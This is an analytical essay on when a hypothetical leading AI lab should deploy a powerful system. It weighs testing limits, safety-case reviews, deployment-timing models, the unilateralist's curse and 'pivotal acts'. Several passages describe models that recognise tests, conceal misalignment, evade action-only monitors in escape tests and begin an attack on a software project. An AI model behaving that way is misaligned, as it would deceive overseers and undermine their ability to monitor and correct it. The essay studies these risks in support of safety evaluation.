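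Testing also has limits, since even a run without failures can't show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose Alder gives the system 3,000 test tasks and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*) to the power of 3,000. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 in 1,000, so Alder can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than that. In general, after *n* tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit is about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

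A limit of 1 failure in 1,000 tasks is not very reassuring for a system that works quickly. If Alder's system does 100,000 tasks in its two weeks, the test result is compatible with up to 100 failures. A system that fails once in 10,000 tasks would fail about ten times in that period, yet it has a 74 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests. Lowering the limit to one expected failure over the two weeks would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

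These figures also assume that the tests resemble real use, but dangerous situations may be rare and specific. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed a July test of its Mythos 5 model from one point in the transcript, the model began an attack on a real software project in 83 per cent of the runs. If such a situation came up in one task in 10,000, Alder would have about a 78 per cent chance of seeing no attack in 3,000 randomly chosen tests. Alder would be more likely to find dangerous situations by searching for them than by sampling ordinary tasks, but it could then no longer estimate the real failure rate from the results.

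A model that recognises tests is harder to allow for. METR (2026) raised this as a weakness in the alignment evidence for Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose Alder's system recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in them. Only 300 of the 3,000 tests then give any information, and the limit rises to 1 in 100. If it recognises every test, the tests give no limit. Alder will not know what proportion of tests it recognises, because a system that conceals its behaviour may also conceal that it has recognised a test.

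Alder might also miss some failures. UK AISI built an automated monitor to look for models cheating in its tests, and treats the count as a lower bound because the monitor may miss some cases. If Alder's graders catch only half of all failures, a clean run of 3,000 supports a limit of 1 in 500.

The wording of a test can also change the result. In November 2026, Anthropic warned that scores may depend on details such as whether questions are multiple-choice, and that a model may handle the first message well but go wrong by the fifth (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

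### METR's review of a real case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a real example of such a case. For models up to 15 July, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings was low, up from very low in its previous report, in February.

Anthropic's argument has eight main claims. It argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that the misalignment it knows about is likely to do little harm. It considers it very unlikely that a model is severely misaligned across many situations without anyone having noticed, and thinks that hidden misalignment confined to particular situations would probably do little harm. Other claims concern the safeguards that would limit the damage, whether the list of threats is complete, and the risk that somebody has deliberately misaligned a model.

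Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking it has not missed severe, widespread misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, a study of how it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. It judges that each reason alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but that together they make it "very unlikely". That is reasonable if the reasons are largely independent, but a model that hides its aims well could undermine several of them at once.

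Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe, widespread misalignment that nobody had noticed. The safety case therefore relies heavily on the absence of that kind of misalignment, which is also the hardest thing to test for. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often and have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

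METR reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They did not have the access that Anthropic has since promised to outside evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made minor changes and kept its conclusions.

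The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

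A conclusion that rests on limited capabilities may not hold for the next model. In effect, METR accepted the argument that the model's capabilities were too limited to be dangerous, and found the argument that it was aligned too weak on its own. Alder's system is by assumption powerful enough to be dangerous, so Alder could not use the first argument. It would have to show that its system is aligned, which is where METR found Anthropic's evidence weakest.

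In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but doubted part of the company's argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey in which it counted one missing answer as a "no", and METR thought the survey was too small and too coarse to show much. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

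Six months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If a company is slow to recognise that its models have crossed such a threshold, the safeguards that depend on it may start late.

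### Why monitoring is getting harder

If Alder cannot prove that its system is aligned, it can rely more on control. Control depends on seeing what the system is doing, which has become harder. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), an AISI report from May, draws on interviews with 25 experts to examine how people might lose the ability to audit AI systems before use, monitor them during use and investigate them after something goes wrong.

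Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of trouble. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December, AISI reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They are also better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In simulated escape tests, recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did. AISI judged that other methods could not yet fully replace visible reasoning.

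Some of these results come from tests in which AISI told the model to escape or to control its reasoning, so they measure ability rather than inclination. A control argument depends on ability, because it is supposed to hold even if the system tries to cause harm. Monitoring that was good enough for last year's model may therefore not be good enough for this year's, and Alder would have to test it again for each new system.

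Outsiders who have attacked real monitoring systems have found weaknesses quickly. A METR researcher spent three weeks on part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and discovered several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Updates* page records that one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI and also found a number of new ones. The companies can repair these flaws, but one or two people found them within weeks, and thousands of copies of a capable system would have much longer to look for others.

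### Whom Alder has to convince

Alder's leaders have to convince themselves first. They have spent years and a great deal of money on the system and are short of time, so they will be tempted to stop looking for problems once the evidence supports deployment. Alder could guard against this by writing down, before the tests begin, which results would make it stop, and by assigning some staff to look for flaws in its safety case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models was very low but not fully negligible, and it was published with reviews by an internal team and by METR. Anthropic's August report also includes a review by Claude, which may help to find mistakes but cannot establish that Claude is safe.

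A regulator could demand more evidence than Alder would volunteer and stop the deployment if Alder refused. But the regulator would need staff able to judge that evidence, and a company can write a document that meets the rules without revealing much. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and keeps another that it treats as the real one.

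Birch is the hardest audience to convince. It gains commercially if people doubt Alder's system, and the details that would convince its engineers are often the ones that would help them catch up. Even a perfect safety case would not ease its fears about Alder's intentions.

The public has to rely on intermediaries to inspect the evidence, and companies decide how much of it those intermediaries may publish. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's November estimate of the company's speed of progress because the data could have helped competitors. That concern may have been justified, but readers had to take METR's word for the central finding, and one sceptic complained that the report was "missing too much".

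### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Embedded evaluators could let someone outside the company see the secret evidence without revealing it to rivals. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to this arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

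OpenAI made a similar promise. The two companies later joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Earlier reviews had been shorter or narrower. In February and March 2026, for example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic's speed of progress also began before the September promise. In Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described that study as separate from the embedded evaluators.

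In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees ongoing access to internal systems, roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

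Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest one. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio started in this tier, with the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, so METR's terms were an improvement on what the companies had first wanted.

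OpenAI's main published step since September is the three-week test of its monitoring, which ended with a public report in October. The test examined only one safeguard and falls well short of the ongoing access that OpenAI promised.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Some METR staff also have close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR discloses and which might disqualify a financial auditor. The essay appeared a month before METR received its new access, and the ban on vetoes answers part of the complaint. A serious objection remains, because Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it liked, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

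Money raises a similar problem. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although the companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

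The ban on looking at model design could be a severe problem for Alder. If its technique changes how the system is built, an evaluator on METR's terms could not examine the change that is supposed to make the system safe. Alder would have to give evaluators more access than Anthropic does, and would run a greater risk of leaks.

It would also have to invite the evaluators early. METR's October review appeared 97 days after the last date that Anthropic's report covered, though part of that time went on writing the report. Alder's whole lead, after leaks, is also about 97 days. Evaluators who had already worked inside Alder for a year could start checking the system as soon as training ended, while any who arrived then would still be learning their way around when Birch launched its system.

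### Whether an incomplete case is worth making

Ryan Greenblatt doubts that companies will produce convincing safety cases in time. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025) considers what would happen if AI able to outperform top human experts arrived within about four years. A high-assurance case would have to show, in a form others could audit, that the risk of existential catastrophe was very low. To make one, a company would need security good enough to stop the most capable states, and strong evidence that its systems were not secretly working against it. Greenblatt does not expect earlier AI systems to speed up this work enough, and he thinks a company without such a case would probably carry on because its competitors would.

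METR's October review supports the first half of his argument. One of the companies that have worked hardest on these cases could not confidently rule out misalignment in models that METR thought were too limited to cause a catastrophe. Developers would find it harder to make such a case for a more powerful system, and they would have less time to do so in a close race.

An incomplete case can still change what a company does. While preparing transcripts for METR, Anthropic found an incident that its own search had missed. METR's reviewers caught a miscounted survey answer, and the three-week tests gave two companies a list of vulnerabilities to fix. Mowshowitz thinks that risk reports would be easy to game, but he also values them because they often reveal things that are embarrassing or alarming for the companies that write them.

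Suppose Alder thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its technique has failed. It has time for a review that would catch half of all failed techniques, and that would also raise a false alarm about one sound technique in ten. If the review finds nothing, the chance of failure falls to:

(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.9) ≈ 0.06

A clean result from the review cuts the risk of failure by about two-fifths, to about 6 per cent, which makes the few weeks' work worthwhile. If the review raises an alarm instead, the risk rises to about 36 per cent, and Alder has a strong reason to stop and look again. But even after a clean result, the remaining risk is far higher than a high-assurance case would allow, and Alder has to weigh it against the danger of waiting for Birch.

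## Deciding whether to deploy or wait

Whether Alder should wait another month depends on how quickly its own risk is falling and how likely someone else is to cause a catastrophe in the meantime.

### The basic rule

Let *r*(*t*) be the risk that deploying at time *t* causes a catastrophe, and let *h* be the monthly risk that someone else causes one first. Suppose for now that a successful deployment ends the danger from everyone else. The world then comes through safely if nobody causes a catastrophe before *t* and Alder's deployment goes well. The chance of that is:

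P(*t*) = e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *r*(*t*))

Differentiating shows that waiting a little longer improves this chance as long as:

rate at which *r* falls > *h* × (1 − *r*)

The right-hand side is slightly smaller than *h* because a catastrophe caused by someone else makes no difference in the cases where Alder's own deployment would have failed.

Suppose *r* is 10 per cent and falls by one percentage point a month. If *h*, the monthly risk from rivals, is 0.5 per cent, waiting a month adds 0.45 points of risk and removes one, so Alder should wait. If *h* is 2 per cent, waiting adds 1.8 points and removes one, so Alder should deploy. The answer changes when *h* is about 1.1 per cent, and Alder is unlikely to know *h* accurately enough to be sure whether it is above or below that level.

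Safety work usually gets harder once the easy problems are solved. If *r* falls each month by about a tenth of its current value, waiting is worthwhile until *r* falls to *h*/(*h* + 0.1). With *h* at 0.5 per cent, Alder should wait about seven months, until *r* is a little under 5 per cent.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) summarises an earlier, very simple model of deployment risk, in which the best time to deploy is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. This is the same rule with both sides divided by 1 − *r*. The main difference is that the background hazard in that model includes dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which an aligned superintelligence might also prevent.

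Under this rule, publishing a safety technique can lead a rival to deploy when it would otherwise have waited. A project that fears defeat by a rival as much as it fears a catastrophe will use a larger *h* and accept more risk. Suppose Birch's *h* is 3 per cent a month, so it is willing to deploy once its own risk falls to about 23 per cent. If Alder's technique cuts Birch's risk from 30 per cent to 15, Birch's system becomes safer, but Birch now deploys it instead of waiting.

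Assuming that deployment ends the danger from others is a strong assumption. If deployment removes only a fraction *k* of that danger, waiting a month adds a risk of *k* × *h* × (1 − *r*). With *h* at 2 per cent and *k* at one half, the added risk falls from 1.8 percentage points to 0.9, and Alder should wait after all. In this example, deploying now makes sense only if it would remove more than about 56 per cent of the danger from others.

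Waiting can also be dangerous because a project keeps running the systems it already has. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, values a month's pause in development as the protection that a month of safety research gives to all later work, minus the risk of running the current model for that month. Gan's example uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that racing at full speed from automated coding to AI better than top experts would take 18 months and carry a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. In this example, a month's pause at the start cuts the danger ahead by about 8 per cent. After nearly 16 months, a pause does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains for the extra research to make safer. These figures depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which, as Gan says, nobody has measured.

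### Bostrom's argument for a short wait

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. A patient with severe heart disease can have a bypass now and perhaps die on the operating table, or wait for a better surgeon and face a small daily risk of dying that adds up over time. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, so in his view a world without it is not safe either.

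The paper counts the remaining years of life of people who are alive today, and in later versions the quality of those years. It leaves out future generations. Bostrom assumes that people now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching at once is then better than never launching if the risk *x* of killing everyone satisfies:

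(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so the more useful question is how long to wait. Bostrom's model is nearly the same as the basic rule, but replaces the danger from rivals with an ordinary death rate of about 2.5 per cent a year. If the risk of launching falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19 per cent. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival, and put the risk of extinction from other causes at 0.1 per cent a year, would wait until the launch risk fell to about 1 per cent.

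The best delay also depends on how one values the extra years. The table shows three of Bostrom's cases as he adds one assumption after another.

| Assumption | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 20% risk, falling 50% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Launch at once |
| Later years count 3% less each year | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 29 years |
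| In addition, life after the launch is twice as good | Launch at once | Wait 1.9 years | Launch at once |
| In addition, each extra year adds less value | Wait 1.1 years | Wait 2.3 years | Wait 4.4 years |

If safety work halves the risk every year, the best delay is about two to two and a half years under all four sets of values. If it cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, the best delay ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on the values. People who agree that safety research is progressing quickly can therefore agree on roughly when to launch, even if they disagree about how to value a long life.

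A more detailed model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that safety work speeds up once the system is finished, because researchers can then study it directly and use it to help them. In most of the model's scenarios, risk falls at 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months, at 25 per cent a year for the next 12 months, and more slowly after that. The best pause is often exactly 3.6 or 15.6 months, the points where Bostrom assumed that progress slows. The model gives a good reason to pause after finishing the system, but the length of the pause depends largely on the assumed rates.

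Bostrom also lets the developer run safety tests and act on the results. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it fails. Compared with having no tests, testing brings the average launch forward by about two years in one scenario and pushes it back by almost as much in another.

He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and the second half suits Alder better than the first. Ordinary deaths of 2.5 per cent a year are about 0.2 per cent a month. If Alder adds these to a monthly risk of 0.5 per cent from rivals, waiting a month loses about 0.6 percentage points and gains one. Alder should therefore wait, even counting everyone who dies in the meantime.

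### Whether only people now alive should count

When Bostrom posted the paper online, several readers objected to what it counts. Jan Kulveit complained that it reduces people's interests to a crude measure of welfare. People alive today also want their children to survive and the world not to end, and a count of their own healthy years leaves out both wishes.

Another reader argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations that counted only themselves should have risked everything for even a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had. This reader also thought the choice of ethical framework determined the answer in advance.

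Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the view as a whole, but thinks it may be part of a sounder one and is worth working out separately. He pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones. A third reader defended the approach with evidence that most people care little about the distant future, including falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked directly.

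The critics reasonably reply that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. Even moderate concern for them changes the result. If losing all future generations is just as bad as losing everyone alive today, then in the example where risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is about 10 per cent instead of 19. Greater concern for the future lowers the acceptable risk further, and Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile on such a view if they make extinction less likely.

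### "Someone else will do it anyway"

A project that has not finished its safety work may still use the marginal-risk argument to justify deploying, which is that others will deploy something as bad or worse anyway. Companies have left room for this argument in their own rules. For example, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) points to a provision on competitive dynamics that could make OpenAI more willing to deploy dangerous capabilities.

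Suppose Alder's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and Birch's has a 30 per cent chance. If Birch deploys whatever Alder does, and the two risks are independent, then deploying Alder's system as well lowers the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 70 per cent to 63 per cent:

0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

Alder should deploy only if doing so makes Birch's system less dangerous. In this example, deployment must bring the risk from Birch below about 22 per cent to make up for the risk Alder's system adds. If Birch would do the same harm anyway, Alder should leave its system switched off, even though Birch's is worse.

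Birch can make the same argument about Alder. Suppose each system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but each project believes that its own risk is 10 per cent and the other's is 30. Each deploys hoping to stop the other, but neither succeeds, and the combined risk is 36 per cent. Both projects may be sincere. But the people judging how careless Birch is work for Alder, stand to gain if Alder deploys, and cannot see most of what Birch does about safety. Even a fairly small error could change their decision. In the first example, Alder would switch from waiting to deploying if it mistook a monthly risk of 0.5 per cent for one of 1.2 per cent.

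Anyone who says "anyway" is also assuming that Birch will not react to what Alder does. In an experiment with a simplified AI race, participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026)). Players in a game have much less at stake than a company's directors, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But if Alder launched, Birch would fall behind, which made players in the experiment less careful.

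*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why fear of a catastrophe may not stop Birch from deploying. In its model of two competing states, a catastrophe would ruin both, whichever one caused it. That shared loss cancels out when each state compares deploying with waiting, leaving the fear of coming second.

Restraint also affects rivals, though perhaps not enough. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. When one slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the others slow down too, but only part of the way. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continuously watch and respond to each other. If the danger is low, they race, and if it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium. In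 between, both racing and holding back are stable, so a company that expects its rival to race has good reason to race as well, and the marginal-risk argument can become self-fulfilling.

Deploying is still right in some cases. Suppose Birch has finished training, has no alignment technique, has ignored every warning and will launch in two weeks. Alder puts the risk from Birch's system at 50 per cent, and has good evidence that its own system could find and close enough security holes to reduce that to 10 per cent. If Alder's system carries a 10 per cent risk of its own, deploying it cuts the total risk from 50 per cent to 19. Two more weeks of checking would lower Alder's risk by only half a point, so waiting would be a serious mistake.

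This conclusion holds even if Alder is badly wrong about the risk from Birch. If that risk is 25 per cent and Alder's system would cut it to 5, deploying still lowers the total, to about 15 per cent. But the conclusion depends on what Alder's system can do. If the system would only cut Birch's risk from 25 per cent to 20, deploying raises the total to 28 per cent. Alder therefore needs better evidence about its own plan than about Birch's recklessness, although people in Alder's position usually talk about their rival's recklessness.

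### The unilateralist's curse

Too many projects may deploy even if all of them mean well and none exaggerates the danger from the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which any member of a group can act alone and the act affects everyone. Each member judges whether the act would do more good than harm, and may be wrong. The most optimistic member decides for the whole group, and the larger the group, the more likely that member is to be badly mistaken.

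Suppose five projects could deploy systems built with the same flawed technique, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them deploys is:

1 − (1 − 0.1)^5 ≈ 0.41

With ten projects, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 65 per cent. To keep that chance to 10 per cent for five projects, each would have to make the mistake only about 2 per cent of the time.

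Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of Thomas Austin, who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The projects' mistakes may not be independent, since they read the same research and use similar tests. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong deployment would be 10 per cent instead of 41, but all five would deploy wrongly at once.

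Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The projects can share their evidence before deciding, as far as secrecy allows. A project can also correct for the curse on its own by asking what it should believe if every other project had looked at the question and decided against deploying. In their example, each of four agents reasoning this way requires a much better estimated result before acting than a single agent would. The group can also leave the decision to a vote or an institution. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety, and the pause held until they settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following year.

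Requiring everyone's consent would create the opposite problem, because one mistaken project could block a safe deployment. If each of five projects had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking a safe deployment dangerous, the group would block it 41 per cent of the time. A majority vote avoids both errors better.

History gives some reason to doubt the paper's principle. The paper acknowledges that much progress came from people who ignored the majority, and it discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with the same access presumably would not have. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes that record as evidence against the principle. But people tend to remember the mavericks who were right, and society recovered from the mistakes of those who were wrong, so the record is weak evidence about acting alone when a mistake might kill everyone.

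The curse also applies less well to Alder than to Austin. It assumes that the act has the same value whoever performs it, but Alder has a technique that the others lack. If Birch decides that its own system is too dangerous to deploy, Alder learns little about Alder's system. But if several outside experts examine Alder's technique and all but one think it inadequate, Alder should take their judgment very seriously.

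### How a careful leader could spend its lead

Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. The developer can use the basic rule to time the pause. Suppose Birch is three months from finishing. Until then, the monthly risk from others is 0.5 per cent, and afterwards it is 5 per cent. Alder's own risk starts at 10 per cent and falls by a percentage point a month, and a successful deployment would end the danger from others.

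| When Alder deploys | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Now | 10.0% |
| After 2 months | 8.9% |
| After 3 months, as Birch finishes | 8.4% |
| After 4 months | 11.9% |
| After 6 months | 18.6% |

Alder should use nearly all of its lead but aim to be ready some time before it expects Birch to finish. Alder does not know exactly when that will be, and deploying a month too late adds three and a half points of risk, compared with half a point for deploying a month too early.

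Alder must also decide how capable a system to build before pausing to work on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what current safety knowledge can handle, then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. Once the two companies are level, both hold back if they are not too far beyond what safety knowledge can handle, and race if they are. Stopping early therefore makes the leader's rival more likely to stop too. This mutual restraint is harder to maintain when companies can hide their progress, because a company that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival notices.

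Bostrom would have the leader stop late, when it has the finished system to study. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason not to rush to that point: if developers replace their models twice as quickly, safety researchers have half as long to work with each one. Gan's pacing model compares early and late pauses, and the timing matters much less than whether there is a pause at all. A 12-month pause for safety research at the start cuts the 75 per cent risk to 15 per cent, and no later start does better, because knowledge gained early makes everything that follows safer. A later start is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learned earlier has stopped being useful. The best time to pause is then about nine months in, which leaves a risk of 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a pause at the start.

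Gan turns this into a policy for a developer with a year to spare. The developer puts all its computing power into safety research for twelve months, then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the same development needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. If safety research is at least about 70 per cent as productive as the example assumes, the risk falls to 8 per cent or less. But the developer would serve no customers for two and a half years, and it would need a far longer lead than Alder has.

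Alder should be willing to change its plan if test results are bad. Suppose a last review raises Alder's estimate of its own risk to 36 per cent just as Birch finishes. Each further month of waiting now adds about 3.2 percentage points of risk. If the engineers have found the fault and expect to halve Alder's risk within two months, Alder should wait and let Birch deploy first. If they expect only the usual reduction of one point a month, the rule favours deploying at once, but only if a system with a one-in-three chance of causing a catastrophe could be relied on to stop Birch's system from causing one.

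## What the system would be used for

The case for deploying early depends on Alder's system making Birch's less dangerous, but most uses would not do that. Even if Alder sold an aligned assistant that never harmed a customer, Birch would still finish its own system on schedule and might cause a catastrophe with it.

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. Most of the cards are ordinary AI products, and a few are aces, which stand for superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome, a black ace is a catastrophe, and the dealer keeps going until an ace turns up. If the deck has one red ace and nine black ones, the chance that the red ace comes first is one in ten, whether there are twenty other cards or twenty thousand. Adding ordinary cards only makes the game longer. A card improves the odds only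 if it stops the deal or changes the mix of aces.

The entry lists impressive achievements that would do neither, including curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

The comparison is too strict in one respect, because real products can change how much damage a later system does. If Alder's assistant repairs a lot of faulty software, Birch's system will have fewer security flaws to exploit. The outcome depends on whether any use of Alder's system would reduce the danger enough, and soon enough.

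### One decisive act

The most ambitious proposal is a pivotal act. Yudkowsky's 2015 definition is broader than the usual one and covers any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. But an act counts only if it changes the situation by itself, because almost anything can be connected to the fate of the world by a long enough chain of small effects.

*"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* complains that some people use "pivotal act" for anything that delays AGI by a few years. A commenter replied that a delay can be pivotal if somebody has a plan for using it. If a second project will make the world safe after six years, a six-year delay is enough. But if Alder disables Birch's computers for six months and has nothing new to offer afterward, it will face the same problem again, and Birch will be more hostile.

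One of Arbital's examples is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. During Alder's half-month, each would have more than 400 years to work on alignment. The AI in the example does this by building machines molecule by molecule, which nobody can yet do. The researchers would also have to wait for experiments that run on ordinary computers.

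For choosing among such acts, Yudkowsky (2017) proposes in *Minimality principle* that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that stops the next ones from destroying the world. He measures the danger by the thinking the plan requires from the AI, not by how risky its physical steps look. On this view, a system that usually searches for solutions within one field is safer than one that constantly searches every field for anything that might work. If the job sometimes needs a wider search, the operators should be able to see it, and should have to approve it beforehand and check the results.

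The rule can favour plans that look alarming. Suppose Alder's system could either design a device that disables AI chips or persuade every government to ban large training runs. By Yudkowsky's rule, the device may be the safer plan, although persuasion sounds gentler and everyone whose chips were disabled would call the device an attack. Designing the device takes only engineering, whereas persuasion would require the system to model people's minds and look for ways to influence them, and it could use the same skills on Alder's staff.

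In his essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that a system too weak to be dangerous could not stop other developers, which would mean that Alder cannot avoid this choice by using one. The other developers do not want to be stopped, and they are about as capable as whoever wants to stop them. If a weak system could show how to stop them, people could probably work that out themselves and do it today. The system therefore has to be able to do things that people cannot, and such a system is safe only while its alignment holds. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless its operators actively maintain the properties that keep it stable.

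Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that AI developers use for training. He does not recommend this, but offers it as a rough guide to the power required. He sets a very low bar for success, and would accept a system that could perform a pivotal act with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that people would already have done anything a weak system could do. Some protective work needs a great deal of labour and little originality. Engineers know how to look for security flaws in old software, but there is far more of it than they have time to read. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to trusted organisations, can already do some of this work. A hundred thousand copies of a competent system might make the world considerably harder to attack. That could stop the weaker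 misaligned systems that are likely to come before a superintelligence, though Yudkowsky would answer that it will not stop the superintelligence itself, and he may be right.

### What the intention does to rivals

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticises the view that an aligned project should use its system to shut down all the others by force. He objects to this plan even if the shutdown itself would work. A project has to hold the intention for years before it can act, and Critch argues that the intention does harm throughout that time.

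*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) develops the objection. It argues that if other developers learn that a project means to destroy their chips, they will fear that it may destroy the world by mistake, and they will hurry to carry out a similar plan first. The project also has to recruit people willing to invade other companies' property and cross national borders. Its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with a copy of the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

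A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose Birch's system has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if Alder does nothing. Alder has a plan that would cut this to 5 per cent, using a system that carries a 10 per cent risk of its own, so the total risk if the plan goes ahead is about 14.5 per cent. But Birch hears of the plan and rushes, and its own risk rises to 40 per cent. If Alder has a one-in-three chance of acting before Birch deploys, the overall risk is:

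(1/3 × 14.5%) + (2/3 × 40%) ≈ 31.5%

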